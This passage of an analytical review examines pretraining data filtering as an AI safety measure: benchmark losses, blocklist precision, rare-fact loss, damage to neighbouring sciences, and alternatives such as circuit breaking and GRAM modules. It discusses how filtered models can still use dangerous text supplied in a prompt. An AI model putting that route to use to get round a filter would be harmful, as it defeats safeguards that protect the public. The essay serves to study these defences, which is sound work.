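| Good-AI documents in midtraining | −6 | −2 | +2 | −8 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
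| Good-AI documents after midtraining | −6 | −2 | +1 | −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Bad-AI documents throughout | −2 | −5 | +2 | −12 | +3 | −2 | −7 | −3 |
| Bad-AI documents in midtraining | 0 | −1 | +1 | −8 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bad-AI documents after midtraining | −1 | 0 | +3 | −3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Filtered, with good-AI documents throughout | 0 | −1 | −11 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −2 |

With good-AI documents throughout training, the average score fell by 4 points, or by about 4.6 when calculated from the individual scores. ARC Easy and PIQA each fell by 11 points. The PIQA result is worse than it looks because each question has two options, so guessing scores 50%. By falling from 66% to 55%, the model lost about two thirds of its margin over chance, which is the relative scale that Chen and colleagues use. Their filter removed half that proportion on the weapons test, and they counted it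 as a success.

MMLU accuracy stayed about the same when the documents were included throughout training, but it fell from 53% to 47% when they were added only at the end, a drop far larger than the sampling error on 14,000 questions. Tice and colleagues nevertheless describe MMLU as largely consistent and take this as a sign that the documents did not obviously harm recall of facts. Their description fits the model trained on the documents throughout, but not the two trained on them late. This matters because the team recommends late insertion as the more efficient method, which a developer can apply to an existing base model.

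Tice and colleagues suggest that the scores fell because of the web corpus they used, DCLM. Its developers had tuned it on MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA, among other tests, so almost any addition could lower those scores. They add that the models with documents throughout training received their data in a different order, which may also shift scores, and that they could not afford repeat runs to measure ordinary variation.

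Part of the evidence fits this explanation well. In the model trained with good-AI documents throughout, scores fell by 7 points on average on the four tuned tests and by only 1 on the other three. PIQA fits best. With documents throughout training, its score fell by 11 points when they described good AIs and 12 when they described bad ones. With midtraining documents it fell by 8 for both kinds, and with documents after midtraining by 3 for both. The documents' message made almost no difference, as one would expect if adding any text outside the tuned mix caused the damage. Such close agreement between separately trained models also makes random variation an unlikely cause of the PIQA falls.

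Distance from a tuned optimum does not explain other scores, or why the losses shift from one test to another. Filtering out discussion of AI removed and replaced 9.3% of the pretraining corpus, a much bigger disturbance to a tuned mix than adding 1%, yet it lowered none of the four tuned tests by more than 2 points. Adding documents about good AIs late in training lowered MMLU by 6 points, while the same quantity of documents about bad AIs lowered it by 1 point or not at all. When the team added documents about good AIs to the filtered corpus throughout training, ARC Easy and PIQA hardly changed, but GSM8K fell from 35% to 24%.

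Data order does not explain the MMLU result any better. The models with late documents start from the same pretraining checkpoint as the unfiltered model. Before post-training, the one given documents after midtraining differs from the unfiltered model only by a billion extra tokens. Variation between runs could still be an explanation, since each model was post-trained separately. Tice and colleagues cite research suggesting that training is surprisingly stable across random seeds. If that holds here, the documents probably caused most of the large falls. Otherwise, a fall of a few points in the average could be due to chance, and so could the absence of a larger one.

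Even where the tuning explanation holds, it mainly shows why a drop on a benchmark may overstate the wider harm. To show that the harm is small, the team would need tests that nobody had used for tuning and on which the model scored well enough for a loss to show. Their three untuned tests are poor candidates. IFEval mostly reflects post-training, which was the same for every model. CUTE tests spelling, yet filtering out discussion of AI lowered the score by 5 points for no obvious reason.

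PopQA is the most relevant of the three because many of its questions concern obscure people and things. Its scores stayed between 9% and 11% in every model the team trained. The questions are not multiple choice, so a score of 10% reflects some real knowledge, though not much. If filtering or added documents removed a fifth of that knowledge, the score would fall by only 2 points, and the published figures are rounded to the nearest point.

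Scores that Tice and colleagues report for other developers' models suggest that a model's average on the other seven tests is a poor predictor of its PopQA score. Llama 2 7B, an older model from Meta, averages 45% on the seven tests and scores 18% on PopQA. OLMo 3 7B, a newer model from the Allen Institute for AI, averages 66% but scores only 11% on PopQA, the same as Tice and colleagues' unfiltered model. OLMo 3 is better at mathematics, science and following instructions. The models come from different developers and training recipes, so the comparison cannot show what a safety filter does, but it does show that a model can do better on most benchmarks without knowing more rare facts.

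### What the tests could have detected

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much data may affect the model in unpredictable ways "beyond the scope of standard benchmarks". They think better filters would solve much of the problem. Their own filter was inaccurate, and they expect that a more precise one could remove much less of the harmless text, but they would still not know what their existing models had lost.

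The text that each filter removed suggests where to look for hidden losses. Tice and colleagues built a blocklist that drops any document mentioning HAL 9000 or Skynet, murderous computers from films. It also drops documents that mention an AI or a robot together with a word such as "evil" or "kills". That must remove much science fiction and film criticism. The terms that triggered it most often included "machine learning" and "neural networks", so it also removed harmless technical writing. The team did not test storytelling or knowledge of computing separately, and reported only the overall average for MMLU. They say that a blocklist this blunt is probably unsuitable for production models.

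Chen and colleagues checked their classifiers on documents Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written in answer to exam questions. The harmless examples were answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. This can test whether a classifier distinguishes ordinary science from weapons science in tidy prose, but not how it treats a thriller about a stolen virus or a forum post full of slang about explosives. The researchers also read samples of the documents their filter flagged in the real corpus and found that these matched the intended target. That is reassuring about precision, though they did not say how many they read.

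Only the prose test in the three studies might have covered dialect or creative writing at any length, but the team did not describe its contents. LAMBADA uses fiction, but a model only has to follow a scene well enough to supply one word rather than write a scene, and its scores varied too much for other reasons to show a small loss. None of the three studies tested whether a model could classify abusive or dangerous text. The scenario questions that Tice and colleagues wrote come closest, but a model only has to choose what an AI should do, and it could do that well while failing to tell a threat from a joke.

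The table sets the tests in each study against the five suspected losses.

| Suspected loss | O'Brien and colleagues | Tice and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | Hardly: only through MMLU | In part: PopQA, but with scores near 10% | Hardly: only through MMLU |
| Harmless subjects near the filtered one | In part: school and college biology, without virology or medical genetics | Hardly: computing only within the MMLU average | Yes, for chemistry and biology, though without absolute scores |
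| Dialect and informal language | No | No | Only if the prose test contains it, and then diluted |
| Fiction and other creative writing | Hardly: one-word predictions in LAMBADA | No | Only if the prose test contains it, and then as perplexity |
| Recognising harmful text | No | No | No |

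## Benign text removed by mistake and the loss of rare facts

When a filter removes a harmless page, the model still learns the facts on it if hundreds of other pages carry them, but it may not if only a few do. The damage to the model's knowledge of rare facts depends on how many harmless documents the filter removes and which ones. The biology filter built by O'Brien and colleagues is a useful case because the team published the filter's design, its scores on labelled text and a sample of the documents it removed.

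### How a document passes through the biology filter

The first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 terms. O'Brien and colleagues built it from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had collected as examples of target text. They had Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, extract technical keywords that rarely appear in general writing and then, in a second pass, drop those that were not relevant to biological risk on their own. They kept a term only if target papers made up at least 40% of the labelled biology papers containing it. A term could therefore stay on the list even if most of the papers using it were harmless, and the comparison did not include news, sport or software. A published sample of 100 terms includes "filoviruses" and "viral assembly", but also "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine".

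A document with at most one blocklist term goes straight into the training data. A document with two or more goes to the second stage, or is removed in the stronger version of the filter. The rule does not adjust for length, so a long report is more likely to trigger it than a short post.

The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. It processes a long document in chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk is target text. If the probability for any chunk is above 0.0105, or just over 1%, the filter removes the whole document. The team chose this threshold, which removed about 5% of the midtraining documents.

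### Precision on the test set and on the web

On a test set of labelled papers, the blocklist had 98% recall and 58% precision. When the team added web pages to the test, recall stayed at 98% and precision fell to 44%.

Both precision figures depend on how common target text is in the test. If a share π of the documents is target text, and the filter flags a share r of the target documents and a share f of the harmless ones, then

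precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Target text made up about 43% of the first test set and 36% of the second, but it is far rarer on the web. Calculations from the published figures show that the blocklist wrongly flagged about 53% of the harmless papers in the first test. It flagged only 8.42% of all the pretraining documents, so it wrongly flagged a much smaller share of the harmless documents on the web. Its precision there was still much lower, because there was so little target text.

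Most of the documents that the blocklist flagged were probably harmless. To make the classifier's training data more varied, O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged, and it labelled 8,538 of them (11%) as target text. The classifier's results lead to a similar estimate. With its threshold at 0.5, so that it removes a document only if some passage is more likely than not to be target text, the two-stage filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, compared with 8.42% for the blocklist alone. If the classifier is right, about nine in ten of the documents that the blocklist alone removed were harmless, which is roughly 30 million of the about 410 million documents in the pretraining set. The two estimates are not independent, because the classifier learned partly from Llama's labels, and both could be wrong in the same direction.

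The next table shows how hard it is to escape the base rate. It assumes a recall of 98% throughout.

| Share of harmless documents wrongly flagged | Precision if 1% of documents are target text | Precision if 0.1% are target text |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% (roughly the blocklist on the web) | 12% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 50% |

The right-hand column may be closer to a real safety filter. O'Brien and colleagues removed harmless biology, found in thousands of ordinary papers, as a stand-in for dangerous text. Text that would directly help someone build a weapon is presumably much scarcer. A filter for it could wrongly remove only one in a thousand harmless documents and still remove as many harmless documents as dangerous ones.

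### The documents that the filter removed

The team printed two randomly chosen removals from each of six sources in the midtraining data. All had failed both stages, so they come from the more careful version of the filter. One is a news report on oil prices that mentions a new Covid variant because traders feared it would reduce demand. Another is the Wikipedia page on a 2020 college basketball tournament in Frisco, Texas, which organisers called off after the first day because of the pandemic. The removals also include a programmer's question about how to protect compiled .NET code from reverse engineering, and a set of English sentences with French translations, one of which mentions centres that monitor drought. Neither has anything to do with biology.

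The other samples are closer to the subject, though several are ordinary medicine: a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a summary of research on lung-transplant rejection in mice, and an encyclopedia entry on combination antibiotics. O'Brien and colleagues concluded from their reading that non-technical writing about the social and economic effects of Covid was a common source of false positives, and that most of the removals from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably mistakes. They suspect that translation exercises confused the classifier because its training data was all in English. Most of the removals from midtraining came from a collection of scientific papers, so sampling evenly across sources makes the errors look stranger than they usually were.

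The team did not measure precision on the real corpus, citing the difficulty of labelling large amounts of data. That difficulty applies mainly to recall. If target text makes up about 1% of documents and the filter catches 98% of it, a reader would find only about one miss in every 5,000 documents the filter kept. Measuring precision takes much less labelling, because the reader needs only a sample of the removed documents. With a sample of 400, the standard error would be at most 2.5 percentage points.

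### How recall depends on the number of documents

The classic evidence on rare facts comes from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For trivia questions, such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents in a model's pretraining data that mentioned both the subject and the answer. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of the questions correctly with ten such documents and more than 55% with 10,000. People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the rare questions were not simply harder.

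The counts overstate how often each fact appeared in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the matched documents by hand and found that only a third contained enough information to answer the question. If ten documents match, only about three may state the fact.

They then tested whether the documents caused the recall. After training a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, they picked 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every matching document and trained the model again. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents, but only a little on questions with few, because the original model had already got most of those wrong.

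That result complicates the worry about rare facts, since a model cannot lose a fact it would never have learned. But the experiment deleted every document relevant to a question, which a safety filter won't do to a common fact. Thousands of pages mention Dante and Florence, and a biology filter would keep nearly all of them. The facts most at risk are common enough for an unfiltered model to learn but rare enough for a filter to remove most of their documents.

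Where that band lies depends on the size of the model. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed and had the right details. The topics ranged from fields with millions of published works to subjects with fewer than 50. For the 16 models whose size was known and whose design was comparable, the quality of recall followed an S-shaped curve:

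quality = σ(α · log₁₀ P + β · log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation across the 16 models, and 74 to 94% within single model families. Smith and colleagues suggest that a model stores more facts than it has separate room for, so the facts interfere with one another. Repeating a fact strengthens its trace, they suggest, and adding parameters reduces the interference.

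On this curve, the effect of a change in S is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the current quality. A given proportional cut in a topic's text therefore does the most damage when the model recalls about half of the topic correctly, and very little when it knows nearly all or nearly none of it. This matches the deletion experiment. It is also another reason to distrust filter tests on small models, because a larger model reaches the steep part of the curve on rarer topics. With the same filter, a 7-billion-parameter model could lose almost no rare facts, because it has few to lose, while a model of several hundred billion parameters could lose many. So far this is an inference from the curve, and the curve describes only one kind of fact, published references.

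Other studies also link recall to how often a fact appears in the training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo, an open model with public training data, through six checkpoints and found that a fact's frequency strongly predicted whether the model recalled it. The relationship appeared early and grew stronger during training. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) adds that a model may answer a question correctly at one point in training and wrongly later, so it treats recall as varying with the number of encounters instead of looking for a single moment when the model learns a fact. If a model can forget a fact, later repetitions presumably help preserve it, and a filter that removes most of the documents containing the fact also removes most of those repetitions.

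There is no fixed number of documents below which a model fails to learn. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that models needed fewer presentations to memorise rarer sequences, probably because they encounter these sequences later in training, when they memorise more efficiently. In the 12-layer models, the number of presentations fell roughly as the rank of the sequence to the power −0.7, so a sequence ten times further down the frequency ranking needed about a fifth as many. A single surviving document might therefore be enough for a model to learn a fact if it appears late in a long training run. The result covers only memorisation, however, and a model that can repeat a passage may still fail to answer a question about it.

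### A fact in five documents

Suppose five pages on the web name the doctor who ran a small town's polio ward in the 1950s. Four are local histories that each describe a trial of an "inactivated vaccine" and mention a "subclinical case". Both phrases are in the published sample of blocklist terms. The fifth page is a family tree that gives only the doctor's name and post. A filter that used only the blocklist would remove all four histories and keep the family tree.

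If the filter removed pages at random, it would very rarely remove most of the documents about a rare fact. At a removal rate of 8.42%, a fact with five documents would lose 0.4 of them on average, and the chance of losing four or more would be about 1 in 4,000. But pages about the same obscure thing tend to share vocabulary. If each of the five had an 80% chance of being removed for containing two blocklist terms, the chance of losing at least four would be 74%. A developer can therefore learn very little from the overall removal rate about which facts are gone.

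The cancelled basketball tournament is a real case of such overlap. The filter removed a page about it by mistake, and this is likely to leave a gap because almost any other page about the tournament will also mention Covid, the reason it ended. The filter also wrongly removed the report on the new variant, but that is unlikely to leave a gap about oil prices, because thousands of other articles cover Brent crude, the benchmark.

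BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 points as the number of documents grew a thousandfold, or roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, cutting the documents about the polio doctor from five to one would lower the model's recall by about 7 points. This estimate is rough because it extends the trend below ten documents, where accuracy was already low and the slope may be gentler. If it held, a model asked about 1,000 facts that had each fallen from five documents to one would get about 70 more of them wrong.

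Replacement data would not restore the fact. If the replacement text repeats what survived the filter, the model at most reads the same family tree again. Fresh pages from another web corpus would probably help little, because a fact that is rare in one corpus is usually rare in the others. Kandpal and colleagues compared five pretraining datasets and found that their document counts for the same trivia questions were closely related (rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97). The fresh pages would mostly teach the model more about things it already knew.

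Rare facts also get little testing. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that existing evaluation practices obscure how models behave on rare knowledge.

### Could better filters solve the problem?

O'Brien and colleagues regard better classification as "a tractable engineering problem", not a limit on filtering itself. Their results partly support this view. Raising the classifier's threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5 cut the share of midtraining documents removed from 4.96% to 2.02%, with no new data or training for the classifier.

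Developers of quality filters, which remove junk rather than dangerous text, have already done something similar. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that common rules for cleaning web data throw out specialised writing, a problem Reflection also met. One rule, meant to catch garbled text, dropped any page on which fewer than 80% of the characters were letters, which also removed pages full of formulas. The developers measured each rule's precision on sampled pages, removed five rules and lowered the letter threshold to 26%. The revised rules reached 90% precision and kept 90 to 95% of the high-quality documents in the sample.

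This is good evidence that careful tuning helps, but filtering for safety is harder because harmful text is rarer on the web than junk. By the formula for precision, 90% precision is much easier to reach when the target is common. Even the tuned rules discarded 5 to 10% of the good documents.

A token filter like the one Rathi and Radford built would also help. In the polio example, it might mask the sentences about the vaccine trial but leave the doctor's name, so the fact would remain even though the blocklist had flagged the page.

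Developers can use a better classifier to remove less harmless text at the same recall, or to catch more target text while removing the same amount of harmless text. A developer worried about weapons would probably choose to catch more, as O'Brien and colleagues did, since a missed document may matter more than a lost local history. Nobody has yet published enough to judge that trade-off properly. O'Brien's team released a model trained with the 0.5 threshold but left it out of its main comparison, so the published results do not show how much target or harmless knowledge comes back. *DETER* (2026), a method that trains a model against medical text in addition to filtering that text out, lists the loss of useful neighbouring text among the harms of classifier errors. Its experiments did not vary the quality of the classifier, so they do not show how large that loss is.

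### Supplying the fact in the prompt

The other reply is that a model does not need to remember a rare fact if it can look it up. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their filtered models, although their concern was dangerous knowledge, so they counted success as a weakness of filtering. They took 1,000 abstracts from biology papers in the target set and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. Experts were supposed to be able to answer without help, while non-experts were supposed to struggle without the abstract and find the question trivial with it. Each model answered the questions twice, once from memory and once with the abstract in the prompt.

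The filtered models scored close to chance from memory. When given the abstract, they did much better and nearly matched the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may exist because the best answers draw on both stored knowledge and the text in the prompt. The result is encouraging for facts that a filter removes by mistake, because these models could use a passage containing the answer even though they also lacked most of the related knowledge. A model that lacks facts about one tournament but knows plenty about basketball should find this easier.

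Kandpal and colleagues had found much the same with unfiltered models and rare facts. When they gave models a 300-word Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy rose most on questions about the rarest facts. In a more realistic test, they used a standard search method to fetch three Wikipedia paragraphs. This was also more accurate than answering from memory alone at every level of rarity, with the largest gains on rare facts. But the search method did slightly worse on facts covered by few documents, so rare facts kept some of their disadvantage.

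Both studies tested the easy part of looking something up. The abstract in the biology test always contained the answer, and O'Brien and colleagues compare it to a search tool with perfect retrieval, in which no passage is irrelevant, misleading or in conflict with another. In ordinary use, a model first needs a reason to search. A model with a search tool can find out who ran the polio ward if a user asks. But if the user names the wrong doctor in passing, a model that doesn't remember the right one has no particular reason to check, while one that does might correct the mistake. A model also has to recall facts unprompted to work them into an essay without being asked, or to notice a connection they suggest between two subjects.

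Retrieval also needs a source that still has the page. A developer can search the live web or an unfiltered archive, but a person who runs an open-weight model on a private machine may have neither.

A safety measure that developers may add to filtering could stop users from making up for missing facts by supplying them in the prompt. Because filtered models can use dangerous passages in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other defences. One is circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject. In the same test, filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even when the abstract contained the answer. This is the intended result for dangerous subjects. But if the boundary of the chosen subject is as loose as that of the blocklist, the model would neither remember the harmless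 facts just inside it nor use them when a user pasted in the page. For models that developers keep on their own servers, the team also suggests giving only trusted users access to a database of the filtered knowledge. This would work for subjects that a developer removed on purpose, but the database would not include facts removed by mistake, such as those about the polio ward, because nobody would know they were missing.

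## Losses in the harmless sciences next to a filtered subject

Even a filter that made no mistakes would weaken a model's knowledge of subjects close to the filtered one. A paper on how a dangerous virus enters human cells also contains information about membranes, receptors and experimental method, which the model loses when the paper is removed. Researchers can test for these losses directly because the affected subjects are predictable, whereas pages removed by mistake can be about anything from basketball to .NET code.

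### Why neighbouring subjects suffer

Neighbouring subjects use the same words. "Organophosphate" appears in papers on nerve agents and in leaflets about insecticide poisoning, because both kinds of chemical act on the body in the same way. Rathi and Radford point out that "virus" can be a medical or a computer security term, depending on the words around it. Their token classifier therefore uses the text on both sides of each word, which a simple blocklist cannot do.

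A single document can also cover several subjects. Rathi and Radford trained on FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus selected for educational content, and their document classifier marked 18% of its documents as medical. About half the tokens in those documents were not medical, and a document filter would remove them too. Only 23% of all documents contained no medical words. One of the paper's sample passages is about hydroponic farming and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing, and another is about sweet potatoes that could produce vaccines.

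The third link is harder to remove because a model learns general ideas from specialised text. For example, it also learns about cell walls from a page on how an antibiotic kills bacteria. Rathi and Radford note that some text improves a model's medical ability without containing medical knowledge, and medical text presumably improves non-medical ability too. A better classifier would help with shared words, and a token filter would help with shared documents, but both would still lose the biology that a model could have learned from the removed medical sentences.

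### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Rathi and Radford ran the main experiment on this question. They filtered medicine because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, and chose biology as the related subject to preserve. They trained models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, in four versions: unfiltered, document-filtered, token-filtered by loss masking, and token-filtered by removal.

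Their definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, immunology, virology and medical genetics. It leaves out non-medical biochemistry and genetics, as well as psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and childcare.

Labelling single tokens by hand would have taken far too long, so the researchers used a published set of internal features of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. They had Claude models pick out the features related to medicine and kept 600. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. The label then spread to adjacent tokens that activated at least one, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would count and not only the last word. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels and ran it over the whole corpus.

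Both kinds of token filter use the same training objective. Each token gets a weight mᵢ of 0 if the classifier calls it medical and 1 if not, and training minimises

−Σ mᵢ · ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the context x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, while removal puts placeholders there.

To compare the filters, the researchers trained 521-million-parameter models at a range of thresholds, which removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured loss on medical articles from PubMed and biology preprints from bioRxiv. At any given medical loss, the token-filtered models had lower biology loss than the document-filtered ones.

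The document classifier scored 0.94 on its own task, against 0.89 for the token classifier, on F1, which combines precision and recall into a score between 0 and 1. It is the worse filter because some documents mix the two subjects.

Rathi and Radford removed medical documents from the biology articles in their test, then removed medical tokens from what remained. This makes the comparison between filters cleaner, but the test doesn't measure how well a model handles biology papers that discuss disease, as they often do.

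### Compute slowdown

A rise in loss is hard to interpret by itself, so Rathi and Radford convert it into wasted computing power. Suppose that a filtered model trained with compute C reaches loss L on some kind of text. Let C_base(L) be the compute at which the unfiltered series reaches the same loss. Then

compute slowdown = C / C_base(L)

A slowdown of 1 means that the filter had no effect on that text. At 30, the developer has spent 30 times the compute that the result should have cost. (Their appendix writes the ratio the other way up, so there it comes out as a fraction.)

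For medicine, the largest models showed a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering, and both figures grew with model size. Larger models also trained on proportionally more text, so compute rose roughly with the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, the document-filtered model of 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million, and the model trained with token removal about as well as one of 22 million. The smallest model described has 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 appears to be extrapolated below the range of models trained. It is probably less exact than it sounds, but the gap between 30 and 7,000 is too wide for this to change the comparison.

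Rathi and Radford plot the corresponding curves for biology but state no slowdown for it in their text, so the headline numbers describe only the subject that the filter was supposed to damage. A small rise in biology loss could still be a substantial slowdown. In their scaling curves, loss falls as a power of compute, in proportion to C^(−α), which gives

compute slowdown = (L_filtered / L_unfiltered)^(1/α)

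where both losses are for models trained with the same compute. Because α is small, the exponent 1/α is large. With an illustrative α of 0.05, a rise in biology loss from 3.0 to 3.1 nats would be a slowdown of about 1.9. As far as biology is concerned, the developer would have wasted nearly half the training run.

### Why exam scores barely move

The multiple-choice results look much better. After Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to answer such questions, the filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams but showed "no noticeable degradation" on the parts of MMLU covering biology, other sciences and non-scientific subjects. In the caption to the same results, however, Rathi and Radford write that token filtering slightly reduced ability in biology.

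A model's biology loss can rise while its exam score stays flat. If filtering halved the 1.8-billion-parameter model's effective compute in biology, the model would do about as well in that subject as an unfiltered 1.3-billion-parameter model, and a short exam could hardly detect the difference. A multiple-choice score also depends only on which option the model assigns the highest probability. If filtering makes all four answers to a biology question less probable by the same factor, the model still picks the same one. It would do worse only when it had to produce the technical term itself, as in writing an explanation.

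The same caution applies to the biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues, which brought WMDP-Bio scores close to chance without a notable fall on MMLU's school and college biology. Those two subjects together have about 450 questions. If a filtered and an unfiltered model disagreed on a quarter of them, the standard error of the difference in their scores would be about 2.3 points, so the test could easily miss a loss of 3 or 4 points. The scores do rule out the loss of most ordinary biology along with the dangerous part.

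### A second measurement of the same neighbours

*DETER* offers a partial check by repeating the medicine-and-biology set-up with its own filters and models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. The researchers expected accuracy to be uninformative at these sizes, so they measured the model's loss on the text of the correct answer. Their document filter removed 20% of the corpus, and their token filter removed 15%, or 20% for the largest model. The table gives the change in loss relative to an unfiltered model. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, divides the biology change by the medicine change.

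| Parameters | Filter | General web text | MMLU biology answers | Medical answers | Biology ÷ medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | Document | −0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 | 0.35 |
| 113M | Token | +0.02 | +0.80 | +2.39 | 0.33 |
| 224M | Document | −0.02 | +0.30 | +1.24 | 0.24 |
| 224M | Token | +0.03 | +0.61 | +2.47 | 0.25 |
| 521M | Document | −0.02 | +0.40 | +1.37 | 0.29 |
| 521M | Token | +0.03 | +0.72 | +2.61 | 0.28 |
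| 1,030M | Document | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.35 |
| 1,030M | Token | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.33 |

Document filtering slightly improved the loss on general web text at every size but clearly worsened it on biology. The gains and losses cancel, as described earlier, and the effect is easier to miss here because the general test contains only documents that would have passed the filter.

The biology loss is also no smaller in the largest model than in the middle two. Rathi and Radford argue that a sufficiently large model can learn a kept subject from whatever text remains, even after aggressive filtering. If so, the loss in neighbouring subjects should shrink as models grow. These results show no such decrease up to a billion parameters, but each comes from a single pretraining run, and frontier models are hundreds of times larger.

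The table appears to conflict with the finding that token filters are more selective, because both filters caused about the same loss in biology for each unit of medical loss. Both results can hold if a document filter strict enough to match the token filter's effect on medicine would damage biology disproportionately, as Rathi and Radford's sweep of thresholds suggests. In absolute terms, the token filter caused roughly twice as much biology loss in these models as the document filter did. A developer who switches to token filtering may use the extra precision to remove more of the target and end up with a model that is weaker in neighbouring subjects than before.

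Document filtering did even worse on running text. In the models with 113 million parameters, it raised the loss on biology abstracts by 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as the loss on PubMed text, its target, depending on the training algorithm. The likely reason is the amount of text removed. According to *DETER*, the highest-scoring 5% of the corpus was 94% medical and contained 51% of the medical documents, which implies that medicine makes up about 9% of the corpus. A filter that removes 20% must then take at least as much non-medical text as medical text. Since it removes the documents ranked highest for medical content, most of the non-medical text it takes will be the text that most resembles medicine.

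The same project accidentally produced a far larger hidden capability loss in the suppression steps, which train the model against medical text. The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters, keeps running statistics about earlier updates. When suppression and ordinary training shared those statistics, one small model's loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.6, while its loss on general text fell by 0.01. Guessing at random among 100,000 tokens gives a loss of 11.5, so this model was confidently wrong about biology. With separate statistics, the biology loss rose by 0.57 and the general loss fell by 0.02. A developer who looked only at general text would have had no reason to prefer one version to the other.

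Filtering may cause less spillover when the filtered subject has a clearer boundary. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied models that learn from the amino-acid sequences of proteins instead of text. When the researchers filtered out viral sequences, the loss on viral proteins rose, and the gap widened throughout training. On everything else, the loss rose by less than 0.006 nats in a model with 650 million parameters. It is easier to tell whether a sequence comes from a virus than whether a paragraph is medical, which may explain the difference. But this figure too is an average, over about 246,000 non-viral sequences. If about 1% of that test material closely resembled viral proteins, the loss on it could have risen by almost 0.6 nats while the average rise stayed below 0.006, even if the loss on the rest did not fall.

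### Refilling the gap with neighbouring text

The choice of replacement data may matter as much as the choice of filter. One of O'Brien's co-workers has since said that replacing flagged documents with extra general biology text undid most of the loss of harmless knowledge in their project. The co-worker gave no figures, but the remark implies a loss that a reader would not guess from the published summary.

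Suppose that biology makes up 5% of a corpus and the filter removes a third of that biology, much of it harmless. If the developer refills the gap with random text from the filtered corpus, biology's share falls to 3.4%. If the developer uses only surviving biology, the share returns to 5%, and the model reads each surviving page about one and a half times. The extra repetition should restore the general ideas that neighbouring sciences depend on, because the remaining textbooks and lecture notes contain them. As with rare facts, it cannot restore whatever appeared only in the removed third. School and college exams test mostly the general ideas, so they are likely to make this repair look more complete than it is.

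Some sceptics think that no replacement text can solve the problem. They argue that a model that understood general biology well enough could work out the dangerous parts for itself, as scientists once did, so a filter that reliably prevents this must also damage the general understanding. Others reply that rediscovering a technique is far harder than recalling it, so a model could be good at college biology and poor at weapons. On present evidence, the second position fits small models well, but nobody has shown how capable models can become before it stops holding. Developers' reports that filtering did or did not harm neighbouring subjects are hard to weigh unless they also describe the filter, the replacement text, and whether the tests were exams or practical tasks written by experts.

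Most people never ask a research-level question about viruses, so a company could also offer the filtered model to the public and a second version, trained further on the removed text, to registered scientists. Rathi and Radford suggest a similar arrangement for models that a company keeps on its own servers. They found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, and infer that a developer could teach the missing material back at reasonable cost, though it would still be expensive for an attacker. This would help the specialists the developer has thought of, but a hospital pharmacist or a biology teacher would probably get the public version.

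### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Selective gradient masking is one of two related methods that avoid discarding the text. It reserves some of a model's parameters for the target subject. Training on target text updates only those parameters, and the developer deletes them afterwards. In one test, researchers used it to remove biology from a model trained on the English Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, it balanced forgetting biology against keeping other subjects better than data filtering did. *DETER* also describes it as able to outperform filtering when labels are imperfect. This matters for neighbouring subjects because much of their loss comes from slightly wrong labels. But a good result across all other subjects could still hide a drop in those closest to biology, such as medicine and biochemistry.

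Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a newer method called GRAM, developed with the research firm AE Studio. It adds extra neurons to every layer of the model and divides them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it can use all its existing knowledge to make predictions, but only the virology module changes. The developer can delete that module before release or keep it for trusted users. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language, one training run gave 16 configurations.

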